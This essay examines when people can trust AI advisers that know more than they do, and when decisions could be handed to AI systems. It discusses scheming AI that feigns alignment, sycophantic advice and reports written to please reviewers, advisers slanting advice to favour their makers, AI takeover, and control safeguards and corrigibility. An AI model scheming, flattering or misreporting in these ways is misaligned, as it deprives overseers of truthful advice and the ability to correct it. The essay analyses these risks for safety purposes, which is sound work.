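# Relying on AI advisers more capable than their users during societal transitions

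## Advice from a system that knows more than its user

An AI adviser answers questions or recommends actions, while people decide what to do and then do it. A minister who asks a chatbot to compare two drafts of a treaty is using an adviser. An AI agent carries out actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or placing orders. The same model can fill either role, depending on what people allow it to do.

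AI systems now know more than their users about many questions, and several writers propose relying on them during a transition, meaning a period in which advanced AI changes the economy, science and government faster than institutions normally adapt. Some want governments to seek AI advice early, before the largest decisions. Some would let AI systems make decisions and carry them out, while others would keep human judgement in charge throughout. All these proposals face the same problem, which is that a person who needs advice is usually badly placed to tell whether it is good. Philosophers had worked on this problem for decades before chatbots existed.

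### Believing on another's word

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins by listing things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. Epistemic dependence is having to believe something on another person's word because one cannot assess the reasons oneself. Hardwig described an expert, A, who has good reasons to believe a proposition, and a layman, B, who has none of those reasons but has good reasons to think that A has them. B's belief in the proposition can still be rational, even if B has never done the research, lacks the talent to do it, cannot judge its quality and does not understand A's explanation.

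Deference means adopting an adviser's judgement in place of one's own. Hardwig thought it was often the more rational course, though philosophers still dispute how far it should go. A person who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with crude, untested beliefs. A layperson can raise objections to an expert's view, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are any good, and asking a second expert about the first just means relying on another expert. Scientists also defer to one another. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

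He made one large exception for laymen, who may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who seems biased, dishonest or cowed by colleagues. Such suspicions matter less among experts, because they can test one another's arguments and will find the bias. An AI adviser that outperforms every specialist in its field weakens this protection, because the layman can no longer ask a human expert who is the adviser's equal.

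### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Hardwig offered laypeople little guidance for when experts disagree, beyond suspending belief or choosing on some admittedly non-rational basis. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered this case, in which a novice must decide which of two rival experts to trust more and cannot become an expert before the decision is due. Goldman named five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the judgments of people who rate experts (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. He had human experts in mind, and some of these kinds of evidence remain more useful than others when the expert is an AI system.

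Of the evidence a novice can use to judge an AI adviser, its arguments are the least reliable. The novice usually cannot judge the technical premises, and so can only observe which expert answers every objection, and how readily. Goldman already warned that polish misleads. Language models produce fluent text easily, so their fluency is almost no evidence that they are right. Benjamin Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adds that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that often show people when an expert has reached the limits of their knowledge. This is truer of a program that labels X-rays than of a chatbot, which will supply reasons and hedges on request, though a user who cannot judge the reasons gains little from them.

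Agreement counts for less than it seems to, and Goldman used probability theory to show why. Evidence supports a hypothesis H to the extent that it is likelier when H is true than when H is false. Suppose expert X accepts H. Learning that Y accepts it too adds support only if

> P(Y accepts H, given that X does and H is true) > P(Y accepts H, given that X does and H is false).

Suppose X accepts 80% of true hypotheses like H and 20% of false ones, so that X's acceptance of H multiplies the odds that H is true by 4. If Y follows X nine times in ten whether or not H is true, their agreement still multiplies the odds by only 4. If Y follows X nine times in ten when H is true but three times in ten when it is false, the factor rises to 12. Copies of one AI model resemble the Y in the first case. Polling a hundred of them filters out random errors but leaves every error they share, and models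 from different companies may also share errors if they learned from much the same text. David Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption. Even so, Y's agreement adds no evidence if Y is equally likely to follow X whether H is true or false.

Ratings are a weaker guide to AI advisers than to human experts. Established doctors can examine trainees because they know more medicine, but the nearest equivalent for an AI system is a score from an outside evaluator, who may know less about the subject than the system does.

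Novices can still use evidence of bias to judge an AI adviser, provided they look for it in the right place. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the papers with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Lange suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they work free of social and economic pressure, but the companies that build and sell them are under such pressure. Bias can also come from poor alignment, where alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its users or overseers intend. A poorly aligned adviser could slant its recommendations even if its maker had no stake in the matter, and a novice reading a well-written answer might see no sign of it.

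Track records carry over best to AI advisers, and Goldman thought they might be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction that an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Only an astronomer can assess the prediction now, but anyone there on the day can check it. A novice can therefore tell that someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something, without learning any astronomy. This test is easier to run on an AI system than on a person, because an examiner can ask it thousands of questions with known answers in an afternoon. But it only works for questions whose answers eventually become known. Goldman called his conclusions mixed. A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more sceptical that novices can reliably use disputes between experts to reach a better-justified judgement.

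### What a computer can check

How far ahead of people AI systems are in late 2026 depends a good deal on whether anyone can score the work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. METR rates a task by how long people take to finish it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, on METR's original plot, the length of the tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months, and that the November update found the gains continuing where a program can check the answer. The article also reports poorer results on the update's tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations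 and found none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Part of the reason is that developers train models by trial and error, which works best where a program can mark the answer. The judgement tasks were few and came from one organisation, but they are closer than coding to what a government would want from an adviser.

A large gap in ability need not be a problem when the advice can be checked. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been unproven since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal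 proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer generally does the checking because there are so many steps.

Nobody had to trust Claude or Alpöge, because Lean accepts a proof only after a small program, the kernel, has checked it. Joachim Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) explains that Lean's developers also recommend running several checkers written by other people, in the hope that a bug in one will not recur in another. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that within a day dozens of people had compiled the code and several checkers in different programming languages had accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. Goldman wanted this kind of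 agreement, between sources that reach the answer by separate routes.

A checker confirms that the code proves a statement, but a person still has to confirm that it is the intended statement. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two lines of Lean look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all zero. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October, Buzzard found about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because experts had already vetted its statement in Mathlib, Lean's standard library.

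People can also check a proof without understanding it. According to Leo Torres's *No. 035* (2026), Alpöge reported that written versions of the proof ran past 250,000 pages. Michael Rubinstein ran his own successful checks and has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, which still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A week before the proof appeared, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman argued in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because Lean has verified it is "basically an appeal to authority". He is right that people still depend on a machine, but they now depend on short public programs that anyone with a large enough computer can rerun, rather than on a system whose workings nobody can follow.

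No program can check strategic advice step by step the way it can check a formal proof, and there is no vetted formal definition of a wise course of action to check it against. Suppose an adviser recommends that a government offer a rival power a joint moratorium on some weapon. The recommendation rests on guesses about the rival's intentions, what inspectors would catch, and what would happen otherwise. Whether the advice is wise is a hard-to-check question, meaning that nobody can verify the answer with reasonable resources or in time to matter. Scalable oversight methods let people, or weaker models, supervise systems more capable than themselves. For questions that no proof checker can settle, researchers are trying substitutes such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge.

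### A government with eight weeks to decide

Suppose a company wants to let its AI systems design their successors, with human staff watching but no longer doing the main work, and asks a government for permission. The government has eight weeks to answer, and the most capable adviser it can consult is the company's own model.

The situation is plausible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI progress at the company was running at roughly twice its earlier pace. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times and says most of the speed-up is probably due to AI doing the research. Based on that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately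 slows progress. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029.

"Should we allow it?" combines many questions, which differ in whether and when anyone could check an adviser's answer.

| Kind of question | Example | What could settle it |
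|---|---|---|
| Checkable now | Do the company's safety tests give the same results when government staff rerun them? | A rerun, within days |
| Checkable only later | Will the successors speed up the company's research fivefold within a year? | Waiting until after the deadline |
| Never clearly checkable | Would a year's delay have left the country safer? | Nothing decisive, since only one of the two histories takes place |
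| Turning on values | How much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting for faster medical research? | No measurement; somebody has to choose and answer for it |

Whether an answer can be checked depends partly on who is asking. METR's assessors saw evidence inside Anthropic that outsiders cannot see. They were free to publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but the company redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. A minister who has only the published report may be unable to check an answer that an inspector could check this week. A recommendation can also combine checkable claims, forecasts and value judgements. If the model replies that going ahead is "safe enough", the word "safe" may rest partly on test results and partly on a forecast, while "enough" is a value judgement that the officials may not notice they have delegated.

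### What speed adds

Governments have always had to decide questions whose answers are hard to check, but they have usually had months to argue and some chance of correcting a mistake. A fast transition takes away much of both. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, illustrates this by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. On that timeline, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a far riskier course. Because people would not speed up as the technology did, the paper also describes the same century at its ordinary pace, with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

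A novice's best evidence about an adviser is its track record, but a track record requires similar earlier cases, and no government has ever ruled on machines that design their successors. Waiting for events to show whether the advice was right is also risky, because some choices are hard to reverse. If the government approves such machines and learns a year later that the forecast was wrong, they may have designed several further generations by then.

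The thought experiment shows what a tenfold acceleration would feel like, but it doesn't show that one is coming. A doubling of AI progress at one company is far from a tenfold speed-up of technology in general. But eight weeks is a short time even at today's pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that AI advisers might help significantly, but that human brains and institutional timetables would still delay decisions. The company's model could write a thousand pages of analysis for the ministry overnight, but officials would still have to decide which pages to read.

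## The case for getting AI advice before the largest decisions

If the government starts looking for an adviser on the day the company's application arrives, it has eight weeks to choose one, find out how far to trust it and put it to use. Several writers want building and testing of good advisers to start much sooner, so that governments and AI companies can use them for the largest decisions.

### Disasters that nobody wants

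Lukas Finnveden makes this case in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), where "epistemics" means how people find out what is true. Hardly anyone in power wants AI systems to seize control or humanity to die out. If either happens, Finnveden thinks it will most likely be because people who could have prevented it misjudged the danger. He says he would more than halve his probability of an AI takeover if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk.

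That is a personal estimate, and it assumes that ignorance is the main cause of trouble. A chief executive can understand a danger and still press on because a rival would otherwise get there first. Ozzie Gooen (2025), in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, supports AI advisers but thinks bad major decisions come more often from conflicts of interest or ideological stubbornness than from a lack of intelligence. Often someone had already recommended the right move and nobody listened. Anyone arguing for better advice therefore also has to explain why leaders would act on it, and how it would help when rivals are racing.

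Finnveden argues for starting early because habits of inquiry reinforce themselves. People often choose to learn the truth when the choice is clear, but people who reason badly cannot easily tell which methods would serve them better. In an earlier essay, *Project ideas*, he warned that if things get bad enough, people may no longer have the judgement to switch to better methods. People also support a new method more readily before they know which of their beliefs it will contradict. For example, a ministry that agrees in March to publish a forecasting system's results will find it awkward to disown the system in October if a forecast is unwelcome.

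A later analysis from Forethought gives the Scientific Revolution as an example of good methods leading to better ones, and cults, which cut members off from sceptical relatives, as an example of bad methods leading to worse ones. New AI models also inherit errors from older ones, because they learn partly from text the older models wrote. In the past, anyone who wanted to distort public beliefs needed many willing helpers, and institutions had time to adapt. Cheap AI labour and faster change weaken both protections. Forethought thinks public reasoning could well become much better or much worse than it has ever been, and does not predict which. AI could make it easy to trace claims and get good forecasts, but it could also flood people with plausible errors, help propagandists, and speed up events until even the best tools cannot keep up. The analysis relies on illustrations rather than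 measurements, so it gives a reason to care about the first widely used advisers but doesn't show how much difference they would make.

### Why good advice may come late

More capable models will presumably give better advice, and Finnveden counts this among the best arguments for leaving such questions alone today. But he worries that AI may become able to cause the problems before it can analyse them.

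Finnveden contrasts understanding the world, which includes forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, with building technology, which includes coding, AI research and robotics. An engineer usually finds out quickly whether something works, can often model it precisely, and can work on one part at a time. A strategist gets slow and ambiguous feedback, has to combine messy evidence from many fields, and must correct for political bias. Finnveden notes exceptions to all of this, but the gap METR found between machine-checkable tasks and tasks that call for judgement is what we would expect if he is right.

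Gooen is less worried. He points out that models have also improved at parts of coding that no program can fully score, such as simplicity and good documentation. But a programmer can judge documentation in minutes, and nobody can judge a proposed arms moratorium that fast. Gooen also suggests testing strategic ability by having a model predict what particular experts would conclude after deliberation, or by having it play strategy games such as Civilization V. These tests would catch a poor strategist, but a game has fixed rules and a final score, which real strategic decisions lack.

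A stronger objection to building tools now comes from the advocates themselves. Finnveden expects many of today's improvements to stop mattering within a couple of years, as general models with more computing power overtake specialised tools that rely on hand-built expertise. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds that once AI does most software development, anyone who can pay for enough computing will be able to build strong tools quickly. The scarce resources will then be computing power, users' trust, and ways to tell good answers from bad ones. On this view, it makes more sense to start the work that AI can't speed up, such as recording how good analysts reach their judgements and giving officials time to learn where an adviser goes wrong, than to spend years perfecting a policy chatbot. Finnveden wants governments to see early what such tools can do, but he tentatively guesses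 that developers should improve them elsewhere before offering them to ministries.

### Finding things out and passing them on

Finnveden distinguishes two jobs an AI adviser can do. It can produce knowledge by doing original research, and it can communicate by talking to people and answering their questions. The company's model might do both, forecasting how quickly its successors will improve and then explaining the forecast to the minister. It could do either job badly while doing the other well, for example by giving the minister a misleading summary of a sound forecast.

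For AI as a producer, Finnveden wants developers to disclose how their systems reached their results, and he wants a non-partisan agency that either uses AI to inform government decisions or reviews the departments that do. For AI as a communicator, he proposes independent audits and some legal limits, such as limits on telling different audiences contradictory things.

Finnveden also wants AI to be much better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones. If an adviser convinces officials of 90% of the true claims it argues for and 90% of the false ones, their conviction is no evidence that a claim is true. If it convinces them of only 30% of the false claims, their conviction triples the odds that a claim is true. He cites one test in which 2024 models seemed significantly better at persuading people of truths. More persuasive models could lose that advantage if developers reward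 them simply for persuading people.

Finally, Finnveden distinguishes the knowledge that developers can use for their own goals from the knowledge that only the AI can use. An AI system that learned to predict share prices might form many good hypotheses about the world, but its developers would see only the predicted prices. If the system had goals of its own, it could use what it knew to take people by surprise. Even if it were harmless, people could use its full ability only for goals that are easy to measure, such as profit, and not for goals that are hard to measure, such as learning whether a technology will cause an irreversible catastrophe. Finnveden therefore sees scalable oversight as a way to get better advice as well as safer AI.

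### Would anyone listen?

Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, described in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast how AI advice could have changed the COVID-19 pandemic. He puts the damage at more than $10 trillion. Even a 1% chance each year of a loss that size is an expected loss of $100 billion a year, so governments should have been spending far more on prevention. When the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan, local officials had career reasons to play the outbreak down. If their superiors had trusted an AI adviser, the officials could have reported the outbreak and cited its advice to justify doing so. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held up other laboratories' tests while its own test failed, and an AI adviser could have told the president how much harm the delay would do and that it would lose him votes.

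The US government paid for mass production of vaccines before trials had finished, in a programme called Operation Warp Speed. Shulman thinks it would have been worth spending at least ten times as much, and that officials held back partly because they feared the embarrassment of buying a vaccine that didn't work. Public advice from a trusted system would change their incentives, because a politician who followed it could share the blame if things went wrong, while one who ignored it would look worse.

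This story is told with hindsight, and part of it supports Gooen's doubts. Shulman says that the people who understood the science best already believed a vaccine could arrive much faster than usual, so leaders made too little use of knowledge that already existed. AI would add enough expert labour to find every delay in the system, and a source that voters and officials could all consult.

They might not believe it, however. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, objected that an opposition party could ask its own adviser how to slow the vaccine down before an election. Shulman replied that most people would find this horrifying if they could see it happening, and that politics would change enormously if even 5% of voters switched sides because of good advice about whom to blame. Gooen expects slower progress. Research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock showed that careful forecasting methods can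 do much better than most intellectuals, yet few people use them. Gooen guesses that even if these methods became 50% more accurate, it would be a while before many people noticed.

Shulman also raised the main difficulty in the eight-week example, which is that a leader who wants to act on good advice still needs to know that the advice is good. If someone asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and it recommends rules that favour OpenAI, they have good reason to doubt the answer.

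### Coordinating on a warning

A government may believe a warning and still race because it expects its rivals to. Ben Goldhaber argues in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* that AI advisers could help with this too. He is concerned with an intelligence explosion, which the company in the example wants to start. This is the rapid acceleration that might follow once AI systems can design more capable AI systems.

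1. People turn to AI systems for advice and trust them.
2. The advisers deserve this trust, because they consistently use reliable methods for working out what is true.
3. The advisers share standards of reasoning, so different advisers and their users can trust one another's conclusions.
4. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion really is dangerous, the advisers will therefore warn everyone against it.
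5. Everyone will know that everyone else has had the same warning, and rivals can agree to hold back.

Goldhaber imagines this happening among the public, where a large majority of people discover that they agree with each other and demand a halt, and among governments, whose advisers help them find a stable agreement.

How much shared knowledge helps depends on what each government wants. Suppose two governments must each choose whether to race or hold back, and each values the outcomes like this:

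| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **We race** | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so holding back is better whenever p is above one half. Trusted advisers with shared standards could raise p above that level just by making each side confident that the other understands the danger.

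Suppose instead that racing alone would win a lasting lead worth 4 rather than 2. Racing is then worth 3p + 1, which is more than 3p whatever p is, so mutual understanding will not stop the race. Advisers could still help by changing the payoffs. They might convince both governments that the winner would lose control of its own machines, which would make the lead worth less than 4. They might also design inspections that would catch cheating early. Goldhaber hopes for both kinds of advice.

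He lists six weaknesses in his own case, and they affect different steps. Users might trust the wrong systems, because every developer has a reason to call its product truthful and users may not be able to tell which ones are. Forethought adds that a mediocre tool could win trust early and keep it by promoting itself and disparaging its rivals. If careful developers delay because of this risk, someone else's tool will be first.

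The claim that the advisers deserve trust is the weakest part of the argument. Goldhaber assumes they will produce good answers, then concedes that checking those answers may be too hard. He also notes that AI companies have a strong incentive to play down catastrophic risks, and in the example the company that made the adviser is also the applicant.

Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they like to hear, could break down shared standards. Each government might have an adviser that gives sophisticated reasons for what the government already believed. In a footnote, Goldhaber suggests that good reasoning might produce agreement by itself. He cites a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, which shows that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot keep disagreeing. Goldhaber accepts that real advisers fall short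 of this.

Shulman suggests that if rival parties and countries each trained their own models to predict events accurately, and the models gave the same answers, people could take the agreement as evidence, much as they do when scientists of every religion agree on the age of the dinosaurs. The agreement would be weaker evidence if the models had all learned from much the same text.

Even full agreement on the facts might not be enough, because two governments could both accept a 5% chance of catastrophe and one could still think the medical benefits worth the risk. Goldhaber also worries that developers may build smarter systems faster than trustworthy ones, and that relying on advice may gradually lead people to lose control of decisions. He insists that nobody should train advisers to oppose superintelligence, because advice is not evidence if the adviser's makers chose the answer beforehand.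 A government that builds an honest adviser hoping for a warning therefore has to accept that it may recommend going ahead.

### What kind of adviser to build

Gooen wants to build "AI intellectuals", software for strategic analysis and judgement that might work out which companies would gain from firing their chief executives, or which systems of government do most for economic development. He observes that the commentators his circle trusts most rely on public information and careful analysis, which software should be able to imitate. He expects gradual progress, much as driver-assistance features came before self-driving cars. He would begin with a system about twice as effective as the best human intellectuals and use it to help decide what to do next. This plan would be hard to argue with if people could be fairly confident that the system was more reliable than the experts they consult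 now, but most of the difficulty is in gaining that confidence.

Chris Leong's *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* makes the more ambitious proposal that AI companies stop aiming for an intelligence explosion and aim instead for a "wisdom explosion", in which people and AI systems, perhaps across several organisations, help one another become steadily wiser. Leong thinks this would favour careful people, who are at a disadvantage in a race to build more capable AI because racing brings in resources and they need time to work out how to act. Reckless people, Leong argues, are less likely to want wisdom, would probably need some of it to start the process, and might not know what to ask a wise machine. If they did succeed, they might become wise enough to see that they had been foolish.

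The argument works only if wisdom can be separated from raw ability. Leong hopes that fairly weak models might be enough, but concedes that OpenAI's o1, which gives better answers when it reasons for longer, makes this less likely. He also counts good strategy and coordination as parts of wisdom, which would also help people with bad aims.

In *An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, Leong favours training models to imitate particular people whom the developers consider wise. The usual method of having human raters score a model's answers encourages flattery, and it may take years to see whether advice was wise. Imitations are much easier to check, because developers can ask the living person whether they would really say that. Users could also consult several imitations and see where they disagree, which should discourage them from trusting any one too much. Leong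 calls his assessments "hot-takes", and the approach is clearly limited by the fact that nobody developers might imitate has ever had to make decisions about machines that design their successors.

Researchers don't agree on what wisdom is. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, in *Imagining and building wise machines*, emphasise metacognition, which means managing one's own thinking and includes intellectual humility and seeing things from other perspectives. *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* describes wisdom as mainly fast intuition that comes from long experience. The difference matters to a ministry. If an adviser admits that its forecast rests on two past cases, officials can look up those cases, but they can't do much with even a good hunch.

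### Tools so far

Funders have started to pay for tools that help people reason. In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks of work on pilot projects. Early prototypes from the Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* programme include writing tools that preserve the user's own voice. These are useful, but far from able to advise a cabinet. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* sketches a tool closer to what a minister needs, which would instantly show where a claim came from and how robust it is.

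*WhatIf* (2026) lets people explore large simulations of AI agents while they plan policy. Participants used it to compare alternatives and question surprising results together, rather than to find a single best plan. They rated its usability 70.7 out of 100 on average, but gave more mixed answers about how well they could interpret individual agents. In a study of *AI-Voyager* (2026), which helps people reason about the rules governing AI, participants tried two AI modes and were asked whether either had seemed to steer them towards an interpretation. Researchers can learn from questions like these whether people find a tool usable and whether they feel pushed, but to learn whether it improves decisions, they would have to compare decisions made with and without it.

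*AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (2026) also bears on Shulman's pandemic story. It put a language model in the role of policymaker during simulated outbreaks. It concludes that raw model output may not be good enough for high-stakes policy, and that people building decision aids may need to build explicit knowledge of the problem in around the model. Experts can supply that knowledge for epidemics, but they know far less about AI systems that design their successors.

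### Eight weeks with an adviser already in place

Suppose the same government had started two years earlier. Its officials have asked an adviser several hundred questions about AI progress and scored the answers that can now be checked against events. They have learned, for example, that it is good on technical milestones but too optimistic about how quickly regulators act. They have published the questions they will ask about any application like this one, so nobody can choose the adviser because they like its answer. The opposition and a rival power also have capable advisers, and Finnveden thinks this could be essential for them all to check one another.

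When the application arrives, the ministry can spend its eight weeks on the company's evidence. Its own adviser can look for gaps in the safety tests and question the company's stronger model. Shulman thinks even a weaker model can sometimes force the truth out of a stronger one by cross-examining it. The adviser might also suggest an option between approval and refusal, such as a three-month trial with a cap on computing power and inspectors on site.

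The ministry would still have no track record for its adviser on the question it most wants answered, and the company would probably still have the better model. But officials would know their own adviser's habits, which take time to learn. Gooen guessed in 2025 that even if AI transformed the world within five years, it would take perhaps three of those years for AI intellectuals to become good enough and for institutions to trust them. If he is roughly right, a ministry that starts using an AI adviser only when the application arrives would be starting almost three years too late.

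## The case for handing decisions to AI systems

After two years with an adviser, the ministry's officials would know which of its answers they could rely on and would have less and less reason to check them. Some writers think that taking advice generally leads to deference in this way, and they ask when people should let AI systems make decisions and what those systems would have to be like.

In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes handing off decisions from handing off trust. People have handed off a decision if an AI system makes it in practice, even if a human still has to click "accept". They have handed off trust if the system could do them serious harm and they are counting on it not to. Programmers already do both on a small scale when they accept nearly every change Claude suggests and wouldn't notice if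 it introduced a security hole. On a large scale, AI systems would negotiate treaties or design their own successors.

### When checking becomes too slow

Ryan Greenblatt sets out a strategy for the large version in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026). He uses "defer" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building more capable and better-aligned successors, deal with outside dangers such as a reckless rival, and make the strategic decisions. This combines deference with handing over decisions, since the systems would act on their own judgement. The company in the eight-week example is asking to do much of this.

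Greenblatt starts from the claim that people who refuse to defer to AI systems will fall behind. AI systems no smarter than the best human experts might still work more than 30 times as fast. At that speed, a company that pauses for a week of human review falls thirty weeks' worth of work behind a rival that skips it. Greenblatt also expects that once systems are capable enough, companies will no longer be able to rely on what researchers call control, meaning safeguards that would hold even if an AI system tried to get round them. If the company can't gain more time, he thinks its best option is probably to defer fully to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed to take over safety research and strategy. He doesn't argue for this view in the essay, which is mostly about how to make deference go better.

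He has several reasons for choosing the weakest systems that can do the job. They are less likely to be scheming, which means pretending to be aligned so they can pursue other goals later. People can oversee them more easily on any given task, and thieves or rogue employees could do less harm with them. Once in charge, these systems can also work out whether anyone should build something more capable.

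A smarter system would work faster, but Greenblatt thinks the extra speed would save little time, because people need at least a few months to make deference safe. Suppose those preparations take 13 weeks, and the AI systems then have to do work that would take people a year. At 20 times human speed they need another two and a half weeks, and at 500 times they need less than a day. The faster system saves about a sixth of the total time but is more likely to be scheming.

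The minimum capability required may be high, however. Greenblatt puts it somewhat above the "superhuman AI researcher" that some forecasters now expect in 2027. If deference also requires an AI that learns from a few examples as efficiently as a top human expert, any system that qualifies could train on far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime and soon become vastly superhuman. Greenblatt guesses that deference doesn't require such efficient learning, but he isn't confident, and says the possibility that it does makes his proposal less attractive.

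### What the AI systems would have to be like

Nobody could stop a scheming system after full deference, so the strategy fails if the first systems are schemers. Greenblatt mostly sets this problem aside and makes the large assumption that other work will solve it. He thinks most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months to spare would come from scheming. If developers carry on as they are, he expects slightly more of the risk to come from systems that aren't scheming but lack the judgement or alignment for the job.

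The job involves many questions whose answers are hard to check, such as what a company's safety strategy should be. A system must be able to answer them well and must also really try to. A capable system asked whether the evidence shows that a successor is safe might write a report that reviewers will like instead of looking for the flaw that matters. In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Greenblatt suggested that poor judgement and lack of real effort may be bigger obstacles in practice than AI systems seeking power. Companies have strong commercial reasons to fix failures that customers notice quickly, but much weaker reasons to fix bad strategic advice that nobody can recognise as bad.

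Greenblatt's baseline is an outcome as acceptable as if a diverse group of relatively virtuous safety researchers had done the work. The systems would have to maintain that standard for a very long time. He imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed for months. At that speed, each copy would do nearly seventeen years of work in four months, with hardly any outside contact, and a group of people in that position might well become an echo chamber. Greenblatt proposes tests of whether the systems can maintain the standard under these conditions, but expects the tests to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months.

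Finally, the systems must remain open to correction and shutdown, a property known as corrigibility. Greenblatt defines a corrigible system as one that follows the orders of some designated group of people, is honest with them, and lets them change its instructions. It doesn't manipulate them, and it works to stop other systems, including any it builds, from manipulating them. The group might be part of the US government, though he leaves open who it should be.

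### The basin of good deference

Greenblatt doesn't expect the first systems to meet these standards perfectly. He hopes they will be good enough for each generation to build a successor that is more aligned, wiser and better at managing the situation. He calls the range of starting points from which this would happen the "basin of good deference".

An obvious worry is that errors will build up instead, as they do when people copy a copy. Some simple arithmetic shows what the answer depends on. Let e stand for how far a generation's judgement departs from what people intend. Each generation removes a share c of the error it inherits and adds some new error, d:

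> next e = (1 − c) × e + d

If the systems correct nothing, c is zero and the error grows by d each generation, reaching 10d after ten. If they correct half of what they inherit, the error levels off at 2d. If they make inherited errors worse, c is negative and the error grows at an increasing rate. Greenblatt offers no formula, but relying on the basin amounts to betting that c will stay well above zero and d will stay small, even though each generation is more capable than the one that built it.

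This is a good answer to worries about random mistakes, which later systems can find and fix, but it doesn't work for errors the systems can't recognise. A generation of systems with a slightly wrong standard for what counts as manipulating people would apply the same standard to its successor and approve it. Greenblatt wants varied AI systems to watch one another, and to stop and bring people back in if deference is going badly. Both measures help only if at least one system notices the problem. He also accepts that it may be hard to measure how well deference is going, in which case the systems won't have the information to decide how much effort to spend on improving it.

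Greenblatt says the basin is a conjecture. He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but says it is unclear how it works, how easily developers could get into it and whether it is real at all. He finds it more plausible that the basin exists but is very hard to reach. If there is no basin, people could still defer to AI systems on other tasks, but not on making later deference safe. They would then need a different plan, such as pausing for several decades while humans do the alignment research.

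### Paying to stay in the basin

Keeping each generation trustworthy takes effort that a company could otherwise spend on making it more capable. Greenblatt calls this the "deference-goodness tax" and compares the research needed to keep systems of a given ability inside the basin with the research needed to reach that ability. The tax might be negligible, or the safety work might take ten times as much effort as the capability work.

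Suppose two companies have equal computing power, one is three months ahead, and each step up in ability takes a month of full effort. If the leader faces a tax of 100%, meaning it must do as much extra work as capability work, each step takes it two months. A rival without the tax catches up in six months, after the leader has taken three more steps. If the tax is ten times the capability work, the leader's next step takes eleven months, and the rival reaches the same level in four.

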